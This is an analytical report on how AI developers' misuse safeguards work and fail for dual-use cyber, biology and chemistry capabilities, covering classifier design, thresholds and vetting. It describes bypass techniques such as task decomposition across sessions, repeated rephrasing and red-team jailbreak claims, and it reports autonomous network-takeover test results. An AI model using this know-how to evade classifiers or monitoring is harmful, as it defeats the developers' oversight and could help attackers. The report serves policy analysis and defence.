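# Evaluating Bypasses of Misuse Safeguards on Dual-Use AI Capabilities

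## Misuse safeguards, dual-use tasks and what counts as a bypass

AI models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series write text and computer code on request, and the newest can work through long technical tasks by themselves. Misuse safeguards are the measures developers take to try to stop these models from helping anyone do serious harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or preparing a biological weapon. A bypass, or "jailbreak," is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block.

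The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, records a wide-ranging bypass for every system that the institute, a government testing body, had tried to break. Learning that somebody has bypassed a model therefore tells a developer or a government very little. They need to know how serious the bypass is, which is hard to judge because most of the relevant skills are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, gives the standard example. Finding a weakness in a program lets an attacker exploit it, but also lets a defender repair it first.

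In software security, this overlap is almost complete at the start of an attack and shrinks towards the end. Following one flaw through a whole attack shows this most clearly.

### One flaw, from discovery to attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses that flaw, and a proof of concept is a demonstration version of an exploit.

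React2Shell was a vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. It let attackers run commands on a server without logging in. The flaw was in how one part of React handles data sent from a visitor's browser to the server, according to Sophos' *React2Shell flaw (CVE-2025-55182) exploited for remote code execution*, and it received the maximum score of 10.0 on the standard severity scale. Lachlan Davidson found the flaw and reported it privately to Meta on 29 November 2025. The React team and the web company Vercel released a patch and announced the flaw on 3 December.

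Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, dates the first genuine public proof of concept to about 30 hours after the announcement. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirmed a working, weaponised one on the afternoon of 4 December. By the next day, Davidson had published another proof of concept, Metasploit (a public toolkit of exploits) had a module for the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added React2Shell to its list of flaws under active attack. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's national response team JPCERT/CC, describes a case in which several attackers used the flaw within a short period, causing several incidents at once, including website defacement.

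Defenders do much of the same work as attackers along this path, and the table compares the two. Its last column follows the rules that Anthropic published in July 2026 for Claude Fable 5, its general-use model, and the changes for Fable 5.1 described in Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026).

| Step | What a defender gets | What an attacker gets | Rule for general users of Fable |
|---|---|---|---|
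| Finding the flaw | Knowledge of what to fix | Knowledge of where to break in | Fable 5 blocks hard finds and many easy ones; Fable 5.1 allows the search in source code, but not in compiled programs |
| Writing the patch | A closed hole | A pointer to the hole on every machine still without the patch | Allows it |
| Demonstrating the flaw | Proof that it is real, and a test of the patch | A first draft of an exploit | Fable 5.1 may write inputs that demonstrate a flaw |
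| Building a working exploit | A tool for authorised break-in tests | A way in | Blocks it |
| Acting inside the victim's system (malware, data theft, defacement) | Little, though testers rehearse some of it | The purpose of the attack | Blocks it |

The split in the first row is based on who usually searches for flaws. Defenders tend to have the source code of their own software, while people who look for flaws in a compiled program without the source are more often attackers.

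Some evidence suggests that the line between finding and exploiting flaws reflects a real difference in skill. Anthropic ran three models on about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects, asking each to find a flaw in fully patched software and then build on it. Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards), the older Mythos 5 and the weaker Opus 5 each produced at least a crash that revealed a flaw in roughly 79 or 80 percent of trials. They reached the top grade, which meant hijacking the program's execution, 17, 13 and 4 times respectively. On this test, a rule that allows finding flaws but blocks exploiting them would permit what weaker models can already do and restrict the task at which the strongest model is ahead.

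OpenAI draws its line in a slightly different place. The standard release of GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, although the model can write them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on a hardened operating system in which Astra found several unknown vulnerabilities, wrote proofs of concept for them, and turned one into a complete working exploit, all within 12 hours. The company then had Astra write the vulnerability reports and the patches, so the same model had done the tasks in every row of the table except the last.

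### The layers of protection

Developers rely on four main kinds of safeguard:

- Refusal training. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. The skill itself stays in the model, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, and further training can bring it back out.
- Safety classifiers. These are separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they judge dangerous, usually with some harmless ones as a precaution. In Anthropic's version a cheap probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic, then passes anything that looks cyber-related to a second model for a closer look.
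- Limits on access. The developer keeps the riskiest skills for customers it has vetted. Before Astra's launch OpenAI said that advanced security work would go first to a group of testers and later to defenders, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
- Monitoring after the fact. Staff and automated tools look back over past use for patterns that no single request reveals, such as a user whose questions about an attack technique grow steadily more specific. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly for this reason.

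"Defence in depth" means stacking such imperfect layers so that an attacker has to get past all of them. How much a second layer helps depends on whether it misses the same requests as the first. If each layer misses one dangerous request in ten, one in a hundred gets past both when their misses are unrelated, but one in ten still does when their misses are identical. This is why OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers. A determined attacker will look for requests that both layers miss, so the real rate probably lies between one in a hundred and one in ten.

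No developer claims that its safeguards stop every bypass. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the aim as making each bypass either narrow in what it unlocks or very resource-intensive to produce, and monitoring closely enough to shut down those that succeed.

A bypass of one layer is a weaker finding than a bypass of the whole product. OpenAI's published jailbreak tests, for instance, run against the main model with the production classifiers switched off, so they measure only refusal training. Safeguards are easiest to remove from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter. The UK AI Security Institute notes that users can disable these models' classifiers, cheaply strip out their refusals, and keep using a weakness after the developer has learned of it.

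### What is and is not a bypass

Answering a question that the developer allows is not a bypass, however alarming the answer looks. The boundary can be hard to settle in practice. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on it and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and counted none of them. In one, the model had found and patched a flaw, which the policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and never showed the model the target or the goal. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, but only after a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps.

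Anthropic's view that this was not a bypass is reasonable for the classifiers, which received no forbidden request. It is less convincing for the safeguards as a whole. OpenAI lists the same tactic as a threat, describing a user who combines individually permissible steps, across sessions and accounts, into a harmful whole. Detecting this is a large part of the purpose of monitoring.

What counts as a bypass also depends on the policy in force, so any claim of a bypass should state its date and the policy that applied. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, a bypass that led to the model's temporary suspension in June. By September, the rules for Fable 5.1 allowed anyone to search source code for flaws. When an automated attacker from the testing firm Gray Swan got Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities in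 single code files, Anthropic could therefore report it as permitted use.

Other reports are false alarms: the tester gets past a refusal, but the answer would not help anyone do harm. Shortly after Fable 5's release a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it and drawn out useful information on cybersecurity and chemistry, SecurityWeek reported. Whether such a claim matters depends on what the answers contained. The UK AI Security Institute attaches the same warning to its own figures, because a model's compliance with a harmful request does not show that the information was accurate or that a novice could use it. (A false positive is the opposite mistake, where the safeguard blocks a harmless request.)

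Attacks on the developer's own systems are also a separate matter. Someone who breaks into its servers and copies the model's files has beaten ordinary computer security and doesn't need to trick the model. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to it, is also out of scope, and Anthropic publishes its own. Prompt injection isn't a bypass either, because the user is the victim of a third party who hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack the user's AI agent. A stolen account is a borderline case. OpenAI includes compromised trusted users in its threat model, since a thief who takes over a vetted account gets the restricted help without any clever prompting.

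### How biology and chemistry differ

Security professionals routinely need help with tasks that look dangerous. Fewer legitimate users need the riskiest help in biology and chemistry, and the UK AI Security Institute suggests that such areas may be easier to defend without hindering useful work. Its testers often found bypasses much more easily for other kinds of misuse than for biological misuse, although developers have also put more effort into defending biology.

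Making a pathogen takes materials, equipment and a good deal of practical skill as well as information. OpenAI expects that anyone attempting it would have to come back repeatedly for help tailored to each problem. The company is therefore less worried about one answer getting past one layer of safeguards, because refusals, blocks and bans would have many more chances to stop the person. By contrast, a working exploit for React2Shell was public the day after the vulnerability was announced, and anyone could copy it.

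Both differences have limits. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic could not separate such work cleanly from weapons work, so it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. An August update cut those interventions by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model. The physical barrier is also getting lower. In a study by the UK institute, non-experts who used AI models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who used only the internet.

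### Three questions for any bypass

Anyone judging a bypass, in any field, has to establish how hard it was to find, what it unlocks, and what that adds to the tools people already have. The answers can vary independently. For example, a team of experts might work for weeks on a technique that yields only a routine code review, while a trick from a public forum might get the model to write exploits of all kinds.

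The draft criteria that Anthropic published in June 2026 cover the same topics in four parts. Two parts consider how easily someone can obtain the technique and how much work it takes to turn it into an attack. Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks on which the technique works. Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the technique than with existing tools, including other AI models.

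Capability gain is the easiest part to overlook, because it can't be judged from the model's answer alone. Suppose a bypass had led a model to discover React2Shell. In mid-November 2025, that answer would have given an attacker a way into servers whose owners had no patch and no warning. Three weeks later, the attacker could have used a working exploit from Metasploit instead.

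## Why the same capability is sold and restricted

A bypass can only unlock what a model is able to do. If a developer could build a model that wrote and repaired software well but could not attack it, cyber bypasses would no longer matter. The leading developers have not managed this. They sell models that can do both, under one set of rules for the public and a looser set for customers they trust.

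### Where the attacking skill came from

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it off general sale because it was so good at breaking into software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says the company did not explicitly train the model to do this. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, which also made the model better at patching flaws.

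The word "explicitly" doesn't rule out incidental training on security flaws. A model that learns to fix bugs will see plenty of them, and outsiders can't inspect the training data to find out how many. But the account fits the way Mythos Preview worked. Anthropic's researchers gave it a project's source code on a machine cut off from the internet and asked it, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail, ran the program to test the guess, and added debugging code where it needed a closer look. A programmer tracking down an ordinary crash does the same, except that the model finishes by writing up the flaw with a proof of concept.

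One of its finds was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches of it have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible, but did not check the start. An attacker who sent an absurd starting value could put the system into a state its programmers had thought impossible and crash it remotely. Anyone who understands this knows both what to repair and what to send, so there is no separate knowledge of the attack to withhold.

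Building a working exploit takes more than understanding the flaw, so skill at finding and fixing flaws is partly separate from skill at exploiting them. A month before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic had described its earlier model Opus 4.6 as much better at the first than the second. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, since patched, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. Even Mythos Preview could not build a working exploit for every flaw it found, such as one that let a program inside a virtual machine corrupt the memory of the computer hosting it.

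### Whether training could take it out

Opus 4.6 is the best evidence that a model can be useful for repairing vulnerabilities while being poor at exploiting them. But that gap had closed by the next big model, and Anthropic says it wasn't trying to close it. To keep the two skills separate, a developer would have to limit the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities while its related skills improved.

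The obvious method is to remove material about hacking from the training data, or to train the finished model to forget it. This should work best where the danger lies in particular facts, such as the steps of a laboratory protocol, but it looks much less promising for software. Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on undiscovered flaws because the model could not have memorised them. The OpenBSD flaw was not in any hacking manual, so deleting every manual from the training data would not have removed the model's ability to find it.

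An older experiment suggests the same thing. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained several language models to forget hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. The models' scores on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell close to chance, and they kept most of their general knowledge. However, they also lost introductory knowledge of computer security, which defenders need. The models were far weaker than today's, and the test was multiple choice, so it measured recall and could not show whether they could still find new flaws by reasoning.

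AI developers also have a product reason to leave the skill in. A programmer who can't recognise a dangerous input will write code that accepts it, and the same is presumably true of a model. If the skill were removed, customers who use the model to write software would get code with more vulnerabilities.

### What the coding business is worth

Anthropic's S-1, the filing for its stock market listing, indicates how much money is involved. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about fourteen times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts cash flow for the half-year at $3.9 billion and notes that growth slowed in the third quarter.

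These totals do not separate coding from other work, let alone security from other coding, but the filing gives some indirect signs. Rijo reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) that business users who do not code bring in less than $75 a month each on average, while 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000. If the $100,000 is annual, a customer would need more than 110 of those non-coding users to reach it. Many large companies have that many, so these figures do not prove that coding pays for everything, but they do suggest that office chat alone brings in modest revenue per user.

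AI developers also rely on their models' coding ability for their own work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's S-1 as saying that the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company in that position is unlikely to weaken its model's coding ability to make it worse at hacking, because that would sacrifice part of its main product and slow its own research.

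The remaining option is to control who can use the skill and for what. Commercial pressure affects this option too, because every time a safeguard blocks a harmless request by mistake, it inconveniences a customer, often a paying programmer.

### One model under two sets of rules

Anthropic's first response was to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a limited group of critical industry partners and open-source developers so that they could start securing important systems before similar models became widely available. The research group Epoch AI describes Glasswing as an initiative of more than $100 million.

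By June Anthropic was also selling Fable 5 to the general public, and the current Fable 5.1 is Mythos 5.1 with tighter safeguards. Training one model and selling it twice saves the developer money, and it gives the public the strongest system for everything outside the restricted areas. It also makes a bypass more serious, because a universal bypass of Fable 5.1 would give its user roughly what Anthropic reserves for vetted customers. If the company had sold the public a separate, weaker model, a bypass could not have unlocked more than that model's own abilities.

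OpenAI divides GPT-6 Astra in a similar way, with Daybreak Blue as its trusted-access programme for defenders. OpenAI can revoke this access, and reportedly withdrew it from researchers in August 2026. A security team that builds its daily work around a restricted model therefore risks losing access to it, a risk that attackers using open-weight models don't face.

### What vetting can establish

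A developer can verify an applicant's identity, confirm that their company exists and employs them, and look for a record in the field, such as flaws they have reported to software makers. It can also ask for a description of the work and hold the customer to a contract. These measures deter casual misuse and give investigators a name if something goes wrong.

Vetting a person does not establish what they will do next. Security staff sometimes turn on their employers, and an honest tester can have an exploit stolen. Vetting also reveals little about each target. The same scan is routine work if the server's owner has agreed to it and a crime if not, and the model usually has only the user's word that the owner agreed. A developer could ask for proof that the customer controls the system, for instance by having them place a file on it. That works for a company testing its own website, but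 it works badly for someone studying a widely used open-source library, which runs on millions of machines that belong to other people.

Vetting also makes each approved account more valuable to steal. As a programme admits more people, there are more accounts to steal, and the developer can spend less time on each applicant.

Vetting also favours applicants who are easy to vet, such as a bank or a large software company with lawyers, a security department and an existing contract. A volunteer who maintains a small but important open-source project may have only the code to show. Project Glasswing included open-source developers from the start, which helps, but a limited group cannot include most of the people who maintain the world's software. Everyone else can do only as much defensive work as the general model's rules allow.

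### What restriction costs the seller

Monitoring requires the company to keep records. Anthropic stores Fable customers' data for 30 days, which may not matter much to an individual. But a business's requests may contain unreleased source code or clients' records, and a security firm's may amount to a list of unpatched vulnerabilities in its clients' systems. Some customers will have promised their own clients that no supplier keeps such data, so they must renegotiate those promises, use the model only for less sensitive work, or buy from another company. This is likely to be hardest for the customers with the most sensitive systems to defend.

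The larger drawback is delay. In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause is meant to last until the classifiers improve, and Anthropic has not announced an end date.

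Press coverage has partly merged the release pause with a six-week delay to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. Anthropic put off pretraining until at least January, mainly to protect the next model's files from theft and to improve its alignment, as Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei also mentions limiting the use of a frontier model inside the company while staff strengthened their monitoring. Only the release pause resulted directly from weak misuse safeguards. It is also the more informative delay for anyone studying bypasses, because it means that a leading developer judged its own classifiers inadequate for models it had already built.

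Amodei calls the delays costly and says of the six weeks that US companies "are rarely more than a few months apart." By that reasoning, a release pause of similar length would use up a good part of a company's lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which announced these measures, he writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a commercial lead for its mission. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

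Investors do not seem to have been alarmed. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that shareholders will punish any delay. Mowshowitz gives a reason for caution about the company's commitment, having found that Anthropic's S-1, filed a month earlier, played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The S-1 and the chief executive's essay had different audiences, and the length of the pause will be better evidence of that willingness than either.

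### An earlier rule that caught defenders

Governments have tried to restrict attack software before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 states to control exports of weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software," largely to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

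To count as intrusion software, a program had to be designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. It also had to either extract or change data, or alter another program's normal execution path so that it would run instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems for generating, delivering and operating such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

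Many exploits, whoever writes them, run instructions from outside. The definition described this technical effect and took no account of purpose. A researcher who explained a new exploit to a foreign software maker so that it could repair its product might therefore have been exporting controlled technology without a licence. Researchers working across borders, often in a hurry, were less able to apply for licences than surveillance companies, which had lawyers.

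When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, security companies and researchers objected in such numbers that it never brought that version into force. Later that year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Japan over the export rules, although the contest existed to get flaws to manufacturers. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and the response to cyber incidents from the controls on technology. The United States finally applied its own rule in March 2022, with an exception for much defensive work. (Katie Moussouris, who helped to renegotiate the text, took up the related question of code repair in the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5.)

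An AI developer faces the same problem of definition. A rule covering anyone who "writes code that makes a program run outside instructions" would apply to both a criminal and an engineer testing a patch. The Wassenaar members eventually exempted recognisably defensive activities, and Anthropic did something similar when it let Fable 5.1 users search source code for flaws. Anthropic had the advantage of being much faster, changing its rule within about three months, while the Wassenaar members needed four years. But export officials can demand documents and wait, whereas a classifier has to decide in the middle of a conversation, usually without information about who is asking or why.

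### Broad access or holding back

The case for giving defenders broad access starts with the history of fuzzers, programs that feed other programs huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. When fuzzers were first used on a large scale, people feared that attackers would find flaws faster, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this happened. Yet fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool, and the OSS-Fuzz project runs them on open-source software to find flaws for the people who can fix them. The Anthropic team expects the same to happen eventually with language models, as defenders use them to remove bugs before new code ships.

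Sceptics add that restricting a capability may protect nobody if a rival sells it, and that the restriction then mostly inconveniences the company's own customers. Epoch AI reports their observation that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that its launch did not bring a catastrophe. The argument is fair for any single seller, but it is weaker as evidence that the capability is safe to release. OpenAI's models have their own safeguards, and a few weeks without a catastrophe may mean that those safeguards worked or that attackers had not yet learned to use the model. Benchmarks may also miss the abilities that matter. In its own review, Epoch AI found a real jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure of the practical gain in finding them.

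The fuzzer comparison has a weakness that Anthropic partly concedes. It writes that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers are careless about release, and that the transition may be rough in any case. At the time of publication, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, and Anthropic was paying contractors to check reports by hand before sending them, to avoid overwhelming the maintainers. Finding flaws had become cheap (a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost about $20,000 and produced several dozen findings), but confirming flaws, repairing them and installing the fixes still took people and time. Broad access helps both sides find flaws faster, but an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while defenders benefit only as fast as they can confirm flaws and get fixes installed.

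A fuzzer also stops at the crash. The newest models can continue through the whole attack, as tests by the UK AI Security Institute in late 2026 show. The institute and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier test networks contained a weak path for models to find, but the builders planted none in this one. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's technical report, describes the aim as testing whether a model could discover and exploit an attack path by itself.

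Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models tested their own guesses about the network and wrote or fixed tools as they needed them, which was new in the institute's network tests. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said the staff had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer."

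Models have also improved quickly. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small and weakly defended simulated network. Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginners' exercises, according to the Institute's April evaluation. At this pace, defenders may get only a few months of exclusive access before the next model makes the last one's restricted skills look ordinary.

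Nobody was defending the network in the test, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A security team might well have noticed an intruder during 15 hours of activity. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the figures do not describe what the public can do with the product on sale. But this makes the test more useful for judging bypasses, because it shows roughly what someone could do after getting past every cyber safeguard. They could carry out an attack that costs less than many professionals earn in a day, without needing to understand it.

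These results strengthen the case for holding back exploitation and unsupervised attacks, but they have much less bearing on whether a programmer should be able to ask for a security review of a file. The two sides of the argument are often talking about different stages of the same process, and a policy can be permissive about one stage and strict about another. Both large developers have moved towards that compromise. In his June essay, Amodei goes further and argues that developers alone should not make the decision. He wants outside testers to assess powerful models for cyber risk, among other dangers, and the government to have the power to block a release, much as an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. He concedes that regulators often lack the information to make such trade-offs well, and the Wassenaar controls are a good example of the result.

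Whoever decides, the compromise depends heavily on the safeguards, because a company that sells one model to everybody relies on them to distinguish a repair from an attack in each request.

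## How safeguards decide what to block and where they fail

A programmer might ask Claude Fable why a server crashes whenever it receives a particular message, and attach the source code and a crash log. An attacker with the same code could send the same request. Some safeguards can intervene before the model starts writing, others while it writes, and others days later.

### The path of a request

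Safeguards first check the input. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the safety classifiers examine everything the model reads, including attached files, web search results, saved memory and data from connected services. A line in the crash log could therefore trigger a block even if the programmer never read it.

If the request passes, the model's refusal training may still lead it to decline or to answer only the harmless part. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company can make GPT-6 Astra's refusals stricter, and extend them to more dual-use topics, for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Two people can therefore ask Astra the same question and get different answers.

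Another check runs while the model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic classifier that examines the answer a few words at a time, together with the question. If an explanation of a crash starts to turn into a working exploit, the classifier can stop the answer partway through.

In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request normally goes to a weaker model. Cyber requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, while biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5. The user sees a notice and a label showing which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up this fallback themselves. Requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback. Opus has safeguards too, and if they block a cyber request, a user with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply to a verification programme.

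The fallback makes a false positive less disruptive, since the programmer still gets an answer from a good model. An attacker gets an answer too, but only one that Opus would have given anyway, so the block withholds only what the first model could have added.

The last layer is a review of stored conversations. Anthropic also uses these records to find harmless requests that the classifiers blocked by mistake. OpenAI says its monitoring for Astra can also stop activity that looks unauthorised.

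### Four categories of cyber use

A classifier needs a definition of what to block. Anthropic published its definition for Fable 5 in July 2026, dividing cyber work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; setting up servers to control hacked machines | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Building an exploit; moving from one compromised machine to the next | Block until Anthropic can limit access to legitimate users |
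| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that are open to the public; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging; installing patches | Allow, apart from accidental blocks |

The ranking depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software, but it bans these techniques because they can do great harm and are often used in real attacks. Whether a high-risk action is legitimate depends on authorisation, which a conversation rarely establishes.

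The July rules classed a search for vulnerabilities as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find the flaw, and as low-risk if they could. This distinction is awkward because nobody can be sure how hard a flaw is to find before finding it, and the answer changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. The later rule for Fable 5.1, which allows searches in source code but not in compiled programs, is cruder but much easier for a classifier to apply, because the difference is visible in the request.

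Some related activities fall outside these categories, including ordinary scams, cheating in video games and bypassing CAPTCHAs. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these and does not consider others harmful.

### Setting the threshold

A classifier typically gives each request a score and blocks those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. In an invented example, 1,000 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful and the other 999,000 are harmless.

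| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 95% | 99% |
| Share of harmless requests flagged | 1% | 5% |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Share of all blocks that are correct | 8.7% | 1.9% |

Moving from A to B stops 40 more harmful requests and blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or 999 for each harmful request stopped. This is a bad tradeoff if the 40 requests would have led to a few routine network scans, but perhaps a good one if any of them would have helped to shut down a hospital.

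Harmful requests are rare, which explains the last row. More than nine in ten of the requests that Setting A blocks are harmless, even though it blocks only one harmless request in a hundred. A blocked user is therefore probably innocent, so a developer has good reason to offer them a weaker model before considering a ban.

In the example, everyone also asks only once. Suppose an attacker rephrases a request 100 times and has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through each time. The chance of at least one success is then about 63 percent, even under the stricter setting. Real attempts are not independent, and a hundred blocks in a row should alert whoever monitors the account. Still, a low miss rate on ordinary traffic is weak evidence of protection against a persistent attacker.

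Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the developer needs a better classifier to reduce both. For its August update to Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution," the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content. It described harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to comment, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. The company says the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. It has reported the large drop in blocks, but not how many more harmful requests now get through.

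### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately operates closer to setting B. As a precaution, it blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, called the safety margin, so a request has to look clearly safe to be allowed. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin catches harmful requests that look almost harmless. It also limits what a bypass can unlock if it shifts the classifier's judgement only slightly. The user gains access to requests inside the margin, which were probably harmless, while the dangerous ones stay blocked. Without a margin, the same shift would let harmful requests through.

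For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports both a wider margin, because the model is more capable, and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. A change in the definition of "false positive" may partly explain how both can be true. In July, the company used the term for any harmless request that was blocked, including those in the margin. The September document counts only uses that the classifier "is not intended to block," which excludes blocks in the margin because the company intends them. This distinction doesn't matter to customers, so the number of interventions they encounter is a better measure of how much the safeguards hinder them.

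### Measured refusals and computing costs

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported the first published figures for this kind of system. The original version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Anthropic's website, or about 19 conversations, but it added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. That is a large overhead for a company short of chips, since it applies to every request and only a few need to be caught.

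Cunningham and colleagues brought the cost down in stages:

| System | Computing cost of the safeguard (earlier system = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, judging question and answer separately | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one only for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe of the model's internal activity first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

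The probe takes little computation because it reuses calculations the model already makes. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it passed about 5.5 percent of requests to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of all requests for refusal, or roughly 1 in 110 of those the probe passed on. According to Anthropic, the whole system adds about 1 percent to the computation required.

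The drop in the refusal rate from 0.38 to 0.05 percent somewhat overstates the improvement, and is less impressive than the saving in computing. The earlier type of system refused only 0.073 percent in the newer comparison, so much of the drop must come from differences in how the two studies built or measured that system. The final version also refused slightly more than the one before it.

These classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and few customers' requests relate to those subjects. Cyber safeguards, by contrast, have to screen programmers' everyday work. Anthropic reported that when Fable 5 launched, its classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model triggered in just under 5 percent of sessions. Because a session can contain many requests, the burden was not a hundred times what the 0.05 percent figure implies,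 but it was clearly much heavier.

Anthropic's billing rules suggest that the cyber classifier is the least precise of the group. To discourage coordinated attacks, the company charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces anything. These charges apply only to biology, copying attempts and advanced AI development, where the company says its false-positive rates are lowest, and not to cyber requests.

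Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

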